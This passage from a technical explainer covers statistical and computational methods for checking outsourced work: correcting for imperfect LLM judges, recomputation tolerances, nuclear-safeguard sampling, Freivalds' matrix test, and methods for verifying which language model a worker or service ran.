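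These figures also hold only if honest workers make no mistakes. If the ordered model gets 1% of the questions wrong, a good lot has a flag rate of 5.85%, and distinguishing it from a lot with 5% defects takes about 640 checks. The same task took 181 checks with a perfect judge.

### Correcting the defect count

If the requester knows the judge's error rates, the flag-rate formula can be solved for the defect rate:

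estimated defect rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the example judge flags 37 of 400 answers, or 9.25%. The corrected estimate of the defect rate is (0.0925 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 5%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that judge other models. The paper points out that an uncorrected count can be too high or too low. For the example judge, it is too high if fewer than a third of the answers are defective, and too low if more are.

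The denominator measures how well the judge distinguishes sound answers from defective ones. When sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, the judge flags both kinds equally often, and the formula divides by zero. The estimate can also be negative if the judge flags fewer than 5% of the answers, and the requester should then treat it as zero.

To learn the two error rates, the requester has the judge score *calibration* items whose true status is known. Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty from this step in their margin of error. They simulated a judge that flagged 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, using 1,000 scored answers and 200 calibration items. Confidence intervals based on the uncorrected count almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

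The correction still works if the share of defects differs between the calibration items and the lot, provided that the judge's error rates on sound and on defective answers are the same in both. But a judge may be good at spotting the invented answers that a requester wrote for calibration and poor at spotting a worker's. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each combination of judge and model separately, because a judge's errors depend on which model wrote the answers.

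Changing a model judge's instructions can also invalidate an earlier calibration. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied how many of the few worked examples in a judge's prompt ended in acceptance. The judge accepted more answers when more of the examples ended in acceptance, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.79 on two sets of questions about videos. Examples that mostly ended in rejection didn't make the judge correspondingly stricter, but the paper tested only one such group of examples on each question set.

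### The floor set by calibration

Suppose the judge passes 475 of 500 answers known to be sound. The judge's specificity is then about 95%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. If it is really 93%, the judge will flag 7% of the answers in a perfect lot, and the correction will turn this into an estimated defect rate of 2.4%. If it is really 97%, a lot with 2.4% defects will look almost perfect.

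Checking more of the worker's answers measures the flag rate more precisely but doesn't show how many flags are the judge's mistakes. The requester therefore can't detect defect rates below about 2%, however large the sample is. Even if the judge reads an unlimited number of answers, the defect rate has to be nearly 4% before the requester can keep both false alarms and misses at 5%.

The figure of 386 checks assumes that the requester knows the judge's specificity exactly. If they estimate it from 500 known-sound items, they need about 850 checks. Reducing the estimate's margin of error to one percentage point takes about 2,000 known-sound items. Someone has to establish that each one is sound, which takes about 333 hours at ten minutes per item.

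Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of calibration items between sound and defective answers. When most of the lot is sound, most of the calibration items should be too, because the judge's mistakes on sound answers add more uncertainty than mistakes on defective ones. For the example judge and a lot with 5% defects, the rule gives about seven sound items for every defective one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimation itself, and extends the method to judges who do better on some kinds of output than on others.

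### A second judge for flagged answers

A more effective remedy is to have a second, better judge reread the answers the first flags. The second judge can be an expert, or a slower model system that works through explicit checks before giving a verdict, like those surveyed in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026). It reads few answers, so it can cost much more per answer than the first judge.

An answer now counts as a defect only if both judges flag it. If their mistakes are unrelated, the combined rates are

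sensitivity = sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂

specificity = 1 − (1 − specificity₁) × (1 − specificity₂)

Suppose the first judge is the one in the example and the second has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Together they have a sensitivity of 85.5% and a specificity of 99.75%. If the requester tolerates one confirmed flag, 104 checks are enough to keep both error rates below 5%. The first judge alone would need 386. The second judge rereads about five of the 104 answers if the lot is perfect and about ten if 5% of the lot is defective.

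Using two judges also lowers the calibration floor. If the requester runs 500 known-sound answers through both, the margin of error on their combined specificity is less than half a percentage point.

However, the second judge can't recover defects that the first judge passed. If the first has 60% sensitivity, the pair can't exceed 60%, and if the first never notices invented references, the second will never see them. Uganda's rechecking of tuberculosis slides has the same gap.

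The requester can also send the second judge some of the passed answers, but this only detects a first judge who misses a large share of defects. When the example judge reads a lot in which 5% of the answers are defective, only about 0.55% of the answers they pass are defective, and a perfect second judge would have to read 543 of those to have a 95% chance of finding a defective one. If the first judge missed half of all defects, 110 would be enough. Mixing passed answers with flagged ones also keeps the second judge from assuming that everything they receive is suspect.

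The formula for specificity fails if the two judges flag the same correct answers. An unusual but correct answer may look wrong to both, particularly if both are language models. In the worst case, the second judge confirms every false flag and does not improve specificity at all. The requester has to calibrate the two judges together to find out how much the second one helps.

### How well language models judge

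Model judges agree closely with people when they are given the correct answer. In *CIPHER*, Roy Chowdhury, Roy Choudhury and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about financial complaints, hospital notes and police reports. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each response matched a reference answer. Two researchers also judged 750 of the responses, and their agreement with Gemini was 0.91 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.88 to 0.93 across the three subject areas.

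A requester who outsources 10,000 questions usually doesn't have the reference answers, so the judge has to know the subject. The judge's performance can also depend heavily on its instructions. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested whether judges could tell if two database entries described the same thing, using 500 pairs with known answers. With one prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.567 and 0.477 on two datasets, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers report that prompts that showed the judge a label failed, while one without labels revealed some real ability.

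A model may also give a different answer when asked the same question again. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) had a judge compare pairs of items, and for 43% of the pairs its probability of preferring a given item was between 20% and 80%. Asking several times and taking the majority answer reduces this randomness, but doesn't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time.

Researchers disagree about how much models favour their own answers. Several experiments found that a model comparing its own answer with another's tends to choose its own. This could be fair if its answer is better, so later experiments looked only at cases where its answer was worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that because the model has just got these questions wrong, it may not know which answer is better and may choose almost at random.

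To separate ignorance from favouritism, one study replaced the judge's own bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured how much less often the judge chose the replacement. It applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

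Some self-preference remained. Gemma 2 9B favoured its own worse answers with a probability of 43.5%, 22.9 percentage points more than for equally bad answers by other models. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own worse answers with a probability of 33.5%, but it favoured other models' bad answers slightly more.

A judge that passes its own mistakes causes much the same problem for the requester whether it favours its own answers or can't recognise the errors. Roytburg and colleagues' results suggest that the second is the main reason. If so, replacing the judge with a different model won't help much unless the new model is better at the questions the old one finds hard.

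*Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of judge on the same fixed answers. The researchers had language models write programs that simulate processes, such as handling loan applications, and then used the programs to predict what would happen if something changed. Separately written and independently checked simulators supplied the correct answers, so no model's opinion determined which judge was right. The judges included a model that read the answer, a model that read the program, an agent that could run the program, and a set of rule-based tests called Vouch, which the researchers designed themselves.

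The usual check on such programs is whether they reproduce past records. One loan program did so perfectly, because every applicant in the records had spent exactly one day on a form. In a test where an applicant finished in one second, the program still used one day. Comparing the program with the records couldn't reveal this mistake, because the records contained no other duration. Vouch changes an input that never varied in the records and tests whether the output changes as the rules require.

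Programs written by two Claude models gave 277 wrong answers, or 4.4%. The check against past records missed 207 of them, and Vouch missed five. Nearly all of the improvement came from one platform, where Vouch rejected all 202 wrong answers that had passed the records check, but also 123 of 2,052 correct ones. With that specificity of 94%, even this judge would wrongly reject many answers in a sample where most are correct.

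At the same acceptance rate, Vouch accepted fewer wrong answers than judges based on Claude Haiku, a smaller model. It tied with judges based on stronger models, but the researchers tested those on small samples, so it is unclear from this comparison whether rules beat a good model judge. Vouch was also less flexible. When the researchers added one worker to a simulated process, every program failed the records check and Vouch accepted nothing. When they instead accepted an answer only if a model reached the same one by reading the rules, they kept nearly half of the answers, and none were wrong.

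### How much human work a model judge saves

A model judge needs calibration, so the requester still has to pay people to label some answers. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it judges can at best halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision, even if its verdicts are free and unlimited.

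In the method Dorner and colleagues analyse, people label a small random part of the lot while the judge scores a much larger part. The simplest estimate is the judge's average score on the large part, plus the average difference between the human and judge scores on the small part. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. Dorner and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no scores from random samples, no other unbiased method is more precise. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this method needs new human labels from each lot, because the average difference changes with the defect rate.

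A judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model being evaluated answers correctly.

In a lot with 5% defects, the example judge is right 94.75% of the time and the worker 95%, so the limit applies. ρ² is 0.41, so a requester who would have needed 400 human labels still needs at least 236. If only 1% of the answers are defective, ρ² falls to 0.13 and the requester needs at least 348.

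A high rate of agreement with people can therefore be misleading. If 5% of the items in a lot are defective, a judge that passes everything is right 95% of the time but doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed. Dorner and colleagues found that when Llama-3-70B was the judge on a knowledge test, the ranking of the ten best models was badly wrong, although the judge was right on 79% of the questions.

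In their experiments on that test and on a set of chatbot conversations, the possible saving was usually below half, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it judged. It exceeded half only when leading models judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's confidence instead of a yes-or-no verdict helped a little.

Those judges date from 2024, but a better judge doesn't remove the limit if the worker's model has improved as well. Lee and colleagues tested seven newer judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers. They compared using human labels to calibrate a judge, which then scores an unlimited number of answers, with estimating the result from the human labels alone. For all seven judges, the human labels alone gave the more precise estimate, though calibration with Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, calibration was worthwhile even with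 the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

By the same comparison, a judge needs high specificity when defects are rare. If its sensitivity is 90% and 5% of answers are defective, it needs a specificity of about 97% before calibrating it is a better use of human labels than having people read the answers. If 1% are defective, it needs more than 99%.

A judge can reduce the need for human labels further when it is much more accurate than the worker. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model it evaluates could reduce the number of human labels by up to a factor of 20. Such a difference in accuracy could arise when the worker runs a small, cheap model and the judge is far stronger, or when an answer is much easier to check than to produce.

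## Numeric work: recomputing and comparing

Suppose the 20 workers in the running example return numbers instead of text. The requester wants to know the average yearly flood damage to each of 10,000 buildings, and the workers estimate it by simulating a million years of weather for each one. A program can check a sampled building by repeating the simulation and comparing the result with the worker's number, so nobody needs to read the results.

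Recomputing and comparing results removes many of the problems with judges. The repeated simulation supplies a reference value, so the judge doesn't need to know anything about floods, and a program applies the same rule to the last result as to the first. Checking 59 buildings takes 0.6% of the computing time of the whole job. The size of a discrepancy also helps explain it. A difference in the fifteenth digit is probably due to rounding. A number that is 1,000 times too large suggests a mix-up of units, and if all of one worker's estimates are 2% too high, that worker may have used the wrong building prices.

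### Exact matches and tolerances

The requester supplies a seed for each building so that both runs simulate the same million years of weather. A worker who chose the seeds could try several and return whichever result they preferred.

A rerun with the same program, seed and type of machine should match the original result to the last digit, so the requester can insist on an exact match. Faithful results then always pass, and invented results almost never do unless the answer is easy to guess. Replaying a language model with a shared seed follows the same principle but is harder in practice.

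Exact matching can fail honest workers if their machines round differently. Computers usually keep about 16 significant digits, and the order of addition can affect the last one. At that precision, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Two graphics processors may split a long sum into different parts and return slightly different totals. The requester then needs a *tolerance*, the largest difference that still counts as a match. If honest results differ by one part in a trillion, a tolerance of one part in a billion passes all of them and still fails nearly every invented number.

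In some simulations, such as weather or protein folding, a tiny rounding difference between two runs grows until their results have little in common. The requester can ask the worker to save the state of the simulation at regular intervals and commit to the saved states. To check the work, the requester restarts the simulation from one of these states and runs it only as far as the next, before the difference has time to grow.

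Setting a tolerance is hardest when honest results differ by as much as the errors that the requester wants to find. This can happen if the requester can't fix the seed, or if the numbers are measurements of physical objects. Let σ be the standard deviation of the difference between two honest results, and suppose that these differences follow a normal distribution. The tolerance then determines the specificity, and also the sensitivity to an error of any given size:

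| Tolerance | Honest results passed | Flagged if off by 0.5σ | Flagged if off by 1σ | Flagged if off by 3σ | Flagged if off by 5σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2σ | 95.4% | 7% | 16% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 3σ | 99.7% | 0.6% | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| 4σ | 99.99% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 16% | 84% |

A wide tolerance reduces false flags, which greatly increase the number of checks, but it also misses more real errors. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) describes a threshold of about 3σ for comparing single items in nuclear inspections. This threshold rarely flags a sound item, but it passes nearly every error smaller than σ.

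A wide tolerance also helps lazy workers. Suppose the requester doesn't fix the seeds, and a worker simulates 250,000 years per building instead of a million. The estimates are still right on average, but their random error is twice as large. Their differences from the requester's full simulations have a standard deviation of about 1.6σ, so 94% fall within a 3σ tolerance. If the seeds were fixed, the first check would reveal the shortcut.

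### Gross, partial and bias defects

Nuclear inspectors also compare numbers, but they have no seed to fix. A plant's operator declares how much material each container holds, and the inspectors remeasure some of the containers. The IAEA (2022) distinguishes three kinds of defect in its safeguards glossary. In a *gross* defect, all or most of the declared material is missing. In a *partial* defect, a fraction of it is still there. In a *bias* defect, only a small fraction is missing, so a thief who wants a large amount has to take a little from many containers.

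The glossary also divides the detection probability into two parts, the chance that the sample includes a defective item, which rises with a larger sample, and the chance that the measurement identifies that item as defective, which rises with a better instrument. Which improvement the inspectors need more depends on how the thief spreads the theft across the items.

An IAEA inspection manual (1982) gives an example with 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium. The inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing if 1,500 kg is missing, which a thief could obtain by emptying 75 containers. By the formula for finite lots, the inspectors have to check 470 containers to have that chance of including an empty one, but the test can be crude. The manual suggests tipping a container to see whether it weighs roughly what it should. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel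 Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) describes viewing devices that show the Cerenkov light from used reactor fuel stored under water. The IAEA has approved them for gross defects, to verify that the fuel is there.

A thief who expects a crude test will take less from each container. If the test detects only shortfalls above 20%, the thief can take 4 kg from each of 375 containers. Inspectors then need a more precise instrument, but they have to measure only 96 containers because five times as many are defective.

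The thief could also take 125 grams from every container, or about 0.6% of its contents. Any container the inspectors choose will then be defective, but they need precise measurements to detect the loss.

| How the thief takes 1,500 kg | Containers affected | Missing from each | What the inspectors need | Containers to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gross | 75 | 20 kg | A crude yes-or-no test | 470 |
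| Partial | 375 | 4 kg | A measurement that reveals a 20% shortfall | 96 |
| Bias | 12,000 | 0.125 kg | Precise measurements and a test on their average | 44, if σ is 0.25 kg |

The inspectors have to prepare for all three, since a thief will choose whichever method they have neglected. If they measured only a few containers precisely, the thief could take 4 kg from selected containers and hope that none of them were sampled. The manual therefore uses the larger of the two sample sizes for the precise instrument, here 96.

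Spreading the theft over different kinds of material doesn't help the thief either, because inspectors following the manual size the sample for each kind as if all 1,500 kg had come from it. If the thief takes 400 kg of one kind, 1,000 kg of another and 100 kg of a third, the inspectors' chances of missing each theft are 45%, 14% and 81%. Multiplied together, these give a 5% chance of missing all three. A requester with several separate lots can use the same method to guard against a given total number of defects.

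The stage at which inspectors measure also matters. In *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation*, Reardon, Mullen and Harms (1981) studied factories that press uranium into pellets and load them into metal rods. They concluded that inspectors with enough time could find gross defects at any stage. Inspectors could also find partial and bias defects before the pellets were loaded, though perhaps less often than the IAEA wanted, but after loading they probably couldn't without extra measures such as surveillance. The study assumed measurement errors of about 1% for a finished rod and about 0.1% for loose pellets. In the flood example, a requester who receives only one total for a whole town has a similar problem, and should ask for the estimate for each building.

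### Testing the average difference

Suppose σ is 250 grams in the uranium example, so taking 125 grams from every container shifts every difference by half a standard deviation. Inspectors who flag only shortfalls above 3σ, or 750 grams, will flag such a container about 0.6% of the time. If they measure 44 containers, they have a 24% chance of at least one flag, compared with 6% if nothing were missing. Distinguishing the two cases by counting flags, with a 5% chance of each kind of error, would take about 1,500 measurements.

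The pass-fail test works badly here because it treats a shortfall of 700 grams the same as no shortfall. Averaging the differences takes their sizes into account. The random errors partly cancel out, so the mean of n differences has a standard deviation of σ/√n. For 44 containers, this is 250/6.63, or 38 grams. If the inspectors raise an alarm whenever the mean shortfall exceeds 62 grams, they will raise a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing is missing, and will miss a loss of 125 grams from every container 5% of the time.

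In general, the number of pairs needed for these error rates is

n = (3.29 × σ / shift)²

where 3.29 is twice the 1.645 from the formula for imperfect judges. Burr and colleagues round it to 3.3 in an example about detecting a loss of 8 kg of plutonium.

| Shift in every value | Pairs needed | Chance that 44 pairs reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1σ | 11 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5σ | 44 | 95% |
| 0.25σ | 174 | 51% |
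| 0.125σ | 693 | 21% |

Halving the shift quadruples the number of pairs needed. A more precise instrument reduces that number because it reduces σ. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, instruments that leave the material intact have uncertainties of 1% to 10%, while laboratory analysis of samples typically achieves 0.1% to 1%. The inspectors would need to measure 693 containers to detect the missing 125 grams if σ were 5% of a container's contents, but only two if it were 0.25%.

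Inspectors could also count how often the operator's figure is higher than theirs. If nothing is missing, this should happen about half the time, and with a shift of 0.5σ it happens 69% of the time. Distinguishing these two rates takes about 69 pairs, which is more than the test on the mean needs but far fewer than the 3σ tolerance needs. One wildly wrong measurement also can't distort the count.

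A test on the mean is worse than checking single items when a few values are badly wrong. Suppose 5% of the values are off by 5σ and the rest are sound. With 44 pairs, a 3σ tolerance on each item raises an alarm 90% of the time, but the test on the mean only 49% of the time. Both tests use the same measurements, so it makes sense to run both, with slightly stricter thresholds to avoid extra false alarms. *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests* examines this combination for the IAEA, whose plans are based only on tests of single items, including whether it would allow smaller samples.

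All these calculations require a good estimate of σ, which inspectors get from earlier pairs of measurements. Burr and colleagues simulated how the number of earlier pairs affects the calculated sample size in a case where the correct size was 22. When they estimated the errors from only four pairs, the calculated size was typically off by about 13. Using more pairs reduced the typical difference to between six and eight. A requester who has never compared honest results from different machines should do so before choosing a tolerance.

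### Checks that cost less than redoing the work

Some answers are much easier to verify than to find. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take years, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them together.

Multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, is another example. Lecture notes from the University of Washington's *Randomized Algorithms and Probabilistic Analysis* describe a test that Freivalds published in 1977, one of the first published uses of randomness in an algorithm. Suppose the requester sends these two matrices to a worker:

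| A | | B | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The correct product AB has the rows (4, 13) and (11, 27), but the worker returns a matrix C with the rows (4, 13) and (11, 28). The requester picks a random list r of zeros and ones, one for each column of C. Suppose r is (1, 1). Multiplying B by r gives (1 + 5, 2 + 3), or (6, 5). Multiplying A by this result gives (2×6 + 1×5, 3×6 + 4×5), or (17, 38). If C were correct, multiplying it by r would give the same pair. It gives (4 + 13, 11 + 28), or (17, 39), so the requester knows that C is wrong without having multiplied A by B.

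The requester would have missed the error with r = (1, 0), because this choice leaves out the second column of C. Of the four possible lists, only (1, 1) and (0, 1) reveal the error.

If C is wrong, at least half of the possible lists r reveal the error, whatever the size of the matrix. To see why, take one wrong entry in C and suppose the requester has chosen every digit of r except the one that multiplies this entry. Changing that digit from 0 to 1 changes the discrepancy in the entry's row by the size of the error, so the discrepancy can be zero for at most one of the two values. Each new random list at least halves the chance of missing the error, so after 20 lists the chance is below one in a million.

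The test saves a lot of computation on big matrices. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes a trillion multiplications by the standard method. One round of the test takes at most 300 million, so 20 rounds take at most six billion. The test is also far better than sampling at finding rare errors. The product has 100 million entries, and if just one is wrong, recomputing 100 random entries would find it only once in a million attempts.

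The worker mustn't know r before returning C, since they could otherwise make the errors cancel out. Rounding can also make the two sides of the comparison differ slightly even when C is right, so the requester again needs a tolerance, and very small errors can go undetected within it. In *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, Mascagni, Ji and Li propose drawing r from a normal distribution instead of using zeros and ones. In exact arithmetic, this would reveal any error with 100% probability, but rounding would still limit how small an error the test can find.

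For other tasks, the requester can use even less computation by accepting a weaker guarantee. In *Spot-Checkers*, Ergün, Kannan and colleagues (1999) study checks that take less time than reading the whole input and output. A spot-checker must pass a correct output, and reject one that is far from correct, with a probability of at least 75%, but it may pass an output with only a few errors. Repeating the check raises this probability.

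Their main example is sorting. Suppose a worker returns a million different numbers, supposedly in ascending order. The requester can't check an entry alone, because its correct place depends on the others. Comparing random pairs of neighbours doesn't work well either. If the worker returns the numbers from 500,001 to 1,000,000 followed by those from 1 to 500,000, only one pair of neighbours is in the wrong order. Comparing entries that are far apart would reveal this error, but it would usually miss swapped neighbours, as in a list that begins 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and continues that way.

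Ergün and colleagues solve this with binary search. The requester picks a random entry and searches for its value as if the list were sorted. The search starts in the middle of the list, moves to the half where the value should be, and repeats until it finds the value or runs out of entries. If the search fails, the list isn't sorted. In a list of a million numbers, the search takes about 20 steps.

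Any two entries that pass this test must be in the right order. Their searches start at the same place and separate at some entry that is larger than one value and no larger than the other, so the smaller value must come first. All the entries that would pass therefore form a sorted list. If the requester would have to remove at least 5% of the entries to leave a sorted list, at least 5% must fail the test, and a random sample of 59 will include at least one of these 95% of the time. Testing 59 entries takes about 1,200 steps for a list of a million numbers.

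The requester also has to check that the worker sorted the right numbers, since a worker could return the list from 1 to 1,000,000, which is sorted whatever the input was. To check this, the requester picks random numbers from the input and searches for them in the output. Ergün and colleagues give similar checks for several other problems, such as whether two sets are equal and whether a list of points forms the outer boundary of a larger set.

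### What numeric checks miss

Rerunning the flood program won't reveal that it treats depths in feet as metres, because the second run repeats the mistake, just as a judge can share the worker's errors. An independently written program might reveal it, but its results would differ slightly for legitimate reasons, so the requester would need a wider tolerance. Freivalds' test is less vulnerable because it doesn't repeat the worker's method. But it can't show whether A and B were the right matrices to multiply, which was the weakness of the Pearl blockchain.

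Invented raw data are harder to detect. Suppose the requester pays workers to measure a river's water level every day and report the readings with monthly averages. The requester can recompute the averages, but they will match even if the workers made up all the readings. Nor can the requester repeat the measurements, as nuclear inspectors can with a stored container, because the water level may have changed since. The requester would need a second source, such as another gauge nearby or someone who visits on random days and takes a reading at the same time as the worker.

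Falsification can also be too small for the measurements to reveal. Averaging reduces random errors, but not *systematic* errors, which affect every measurement in the same way. If the inspectors' scales always read 0.1% too high, the average of 10,000 weighings will also be 0.1% too high. According to the IAEA manual, such errors may make it impossible to reach the intended detection probability with any sample size.

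In the uranium example, suppose the inspectors know only that the systematic error has a standard deviation of 0.1% of a container's contents. To detect 125 grams missing from every container, they must measure 60 containers instead of 44. If the thief takes half as much from each, or 750 kg in total, no number of measurements will keep both the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing the theft at 5%. The inspectors can estimate the systematic error by measuring objects with known contents and then correct for it, but according to the IAEA glossary, an unknown part remains after the correction.

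## Free text: did the stated model write it?

The workers in the running example promised to use a particular model. A requester who has that model could rerun a sampled question and compare the results, as with the flood estimates, but even two runs of that model will usually produce different texts.

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. The program running the model picks one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If "began" has a probability of 60% and "started" 35%, one run may pick "began" and another "started". Every later token depends on the text so far, so the two answers can have little wording in common after that point.

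Removing the randomness doesn't solve the problem. At a *temperature* of zero, the program always takes the token with the highest logit. But rounding still differs between graphics processors, as in the flood simulations, and even on one processor it can depend on how many other requests are running. When two tokens have almost the same logit, these rounding differences determine which one the program takes. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) cite a test in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several commercial services at temperature zero and ran the same models on their own machines. The services' texts never exactly matched the ones produced locally.

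Special software can remove this variation if everyone uses the same model, program and type of processor. Twenty workers with their own machines won't meet that condition, so the requester needs a comparison that tolerates small numerical differences.

### Replaying the text token by token

The strictest check requires the model's weights, so it works only for models whose developers publish them. The requester also has to give the worker a seed for each question. Karvonen and colleagues call their version Token-DiFR.

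The requester runs the model over the worker's answer, rather than generating a second one, and calculates which token should come next at each position, given the worker's text up to that point. A rounding difference then affects only one comparison, because the next one starts from the text the worker returned. This is three to five times faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the positions at once.

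Many programs pick a random token by adding a random number to each logit and taking the token with the highest total. The random numbers depend only on the seed and the temperature, so the requester can reproduce them exactly. The score for each position is

score = highest total − total of the token the worker returned

Suppose the requester calculates these totals at one position:

| Token | Logit | Random number | Total |
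| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| began | 4.00 | 0.10 | 4.10 |
| started | 3.20 | 0.89 | 4.09 |
| opened | 1.10 | 0.40 | 1.50 |

The score is 0 if the worker returned "began" and 0.01 if they returned "started", a difference that rounding could easily explain. "Opened" would score 2.60, which is much harder to explain. The requester caps very high scores so that one odd token can't dominate, averages the scores over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from runs known to be honest.

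Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models, with answers of up to 512 tokens to 2,000 prompts. In most honest set-ups, at least 97% of the worker's tokens matched the ones the requester would have picked. A worker can save memory by using *quantized* weights, which have fewer digits. About 97% of tokens still matched with 8-bit weights, and 92% to 93% matched with 4-bit weights. With the wrong seed, 76% to 85% still matched, because a model is often nearly certain of the next token. A single token is therefore weak evidence, and the check needs many.

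The next table shows how many tokens it took to detect four changes to Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. The detection probabilities are converted from the published scores and averaged over thresholds with a false alarm rate of up to 1%.

| What the worker changed | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used the wrong seed | Over 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
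| Stored the weights in 4 bits | 59% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stored intermediate results in 8 bits | 8% | 18% | 44% | 86% | 100% |
| Used a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three hundred tokens is about 200 English words, so one answer can be enough to detect a 4-bit copy. The paper's main result for this case is an AUC above 0.999, where AUC is the probability that a random altered batch scores higher than a random honest one. AUC slightly overstates how well the method would work in use, because it includes thresholds that would flag many honest workers. The paper doesn't include a test of an entirely different model, but such a model should deviate more than a compressed copy of the right one.

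The small temperature change went undetected because the honest runs came from several kinds of hardware, which made their scores vary more. When the requester used the same hardware and software as the worker, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

Software can matter as much as hardware. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest runs with Hugging Face's program deviated about as much as runs with 8-bit intermediate results, and Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results. A requester who lets workers choose their software therefore has to tolerate differences of that size. The researchers didn't test speculative decoding, a common technique that speeds up a model by having a smaller one draft the text. A worker who used it would have to record extra information for the requester.

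A service that doesn't accept seeds can still be checked at temperature zero, where there are no random numbers to reproduce. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues did this with five services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's output was close to that of the uncompressed model, and Silicon Flow's resembled the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format with an older system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's question), which probably explains much of their deviation. A dishonest service could pass this check by running the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

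### Recording the model's internal values

The worker can provide more evidence by recording some of the numbers the model calculates to produce the logits. The requester then runs the model over the text and checks that the resulting numbers match the recorded ones within a tolerance, which doesn't require a shared seed.

*TOPLOC* (2025) compresses these records to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about four kilobytes for a 500-token answer. It reports detecting changes to the model, prompt or numerical precision with 100% accuracy and no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues, who propose a competing method, dispute this, saying that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses small changes such as quantization. In their tests, the same kind of record revealed 4-bit weights when they set the threshold separately for each case, so the threshold seems to be the main problem. Their method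 needs 25% to 75% less data and detected a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B about 97% of the time from two tokens.

These records show that the worker ran the right model over the text, but not that the model wrote it. A worker could write the answer with a small model and then run the ordered model over it to produce valid records. Karvonen and colleagues argue that workers would have no incentive to do this, since they would still have to run the ordered model. But by their estimate, reading a text is three to five times faster than writing it, so a worker with a small enough model could still save a lot of computation. Replaying the seed as well would expose this.

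In both methods, somebody trustworthy has to run the model. The requester in the running example lacks the hardware for 10,000 answers but could rent a machine to replay 100, which takes only about 0.2% to 0.3% of the computation. VeriLLM, the network designed by Wang and colleagues, gives the checking to its other computers. This helps a requester who can't run the model at all, but the checkers are no more trustworthy than the workers, so the result depends on having enough honest checkers.

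Some processors can also run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't alter, and produce a signed statement of what is in it. Cai and colleagues found that a Llama model run this way on an Nvidia H100 produced about 3% fewer tokens per second with 64 simultaneous requests. The requester has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the worker, and the worker needs suitable hardware.

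### Using the weights without a seed

Without a seed, the requester can still calculate the probability that the ordered model assigns to each token of an answer. Text from another model will contain more tokens with low probabilities. Averaging these scores over all the tokens is simple, but Karvonen and colleagues found that detecting changes such as quantization this way takes about five to ten times as much text as replaying the seed. A worker can also defeat the check by lowering the temperature. Text from a 4-bit copy is, on average, slightly too improbable under the original model, and a lower temperature corrects the average. In their test, this reduced detection nearly to chance, but replaying the seed still exposed the copy.

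*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for individual answers that are unusually surprising. Honest services choose different temperatures, penalise repetition or add their own instructions, but these settings tend to affect every answer. A service that secretly sends one request in ten to a cheaper model produces a few odd answers among many normal ones.

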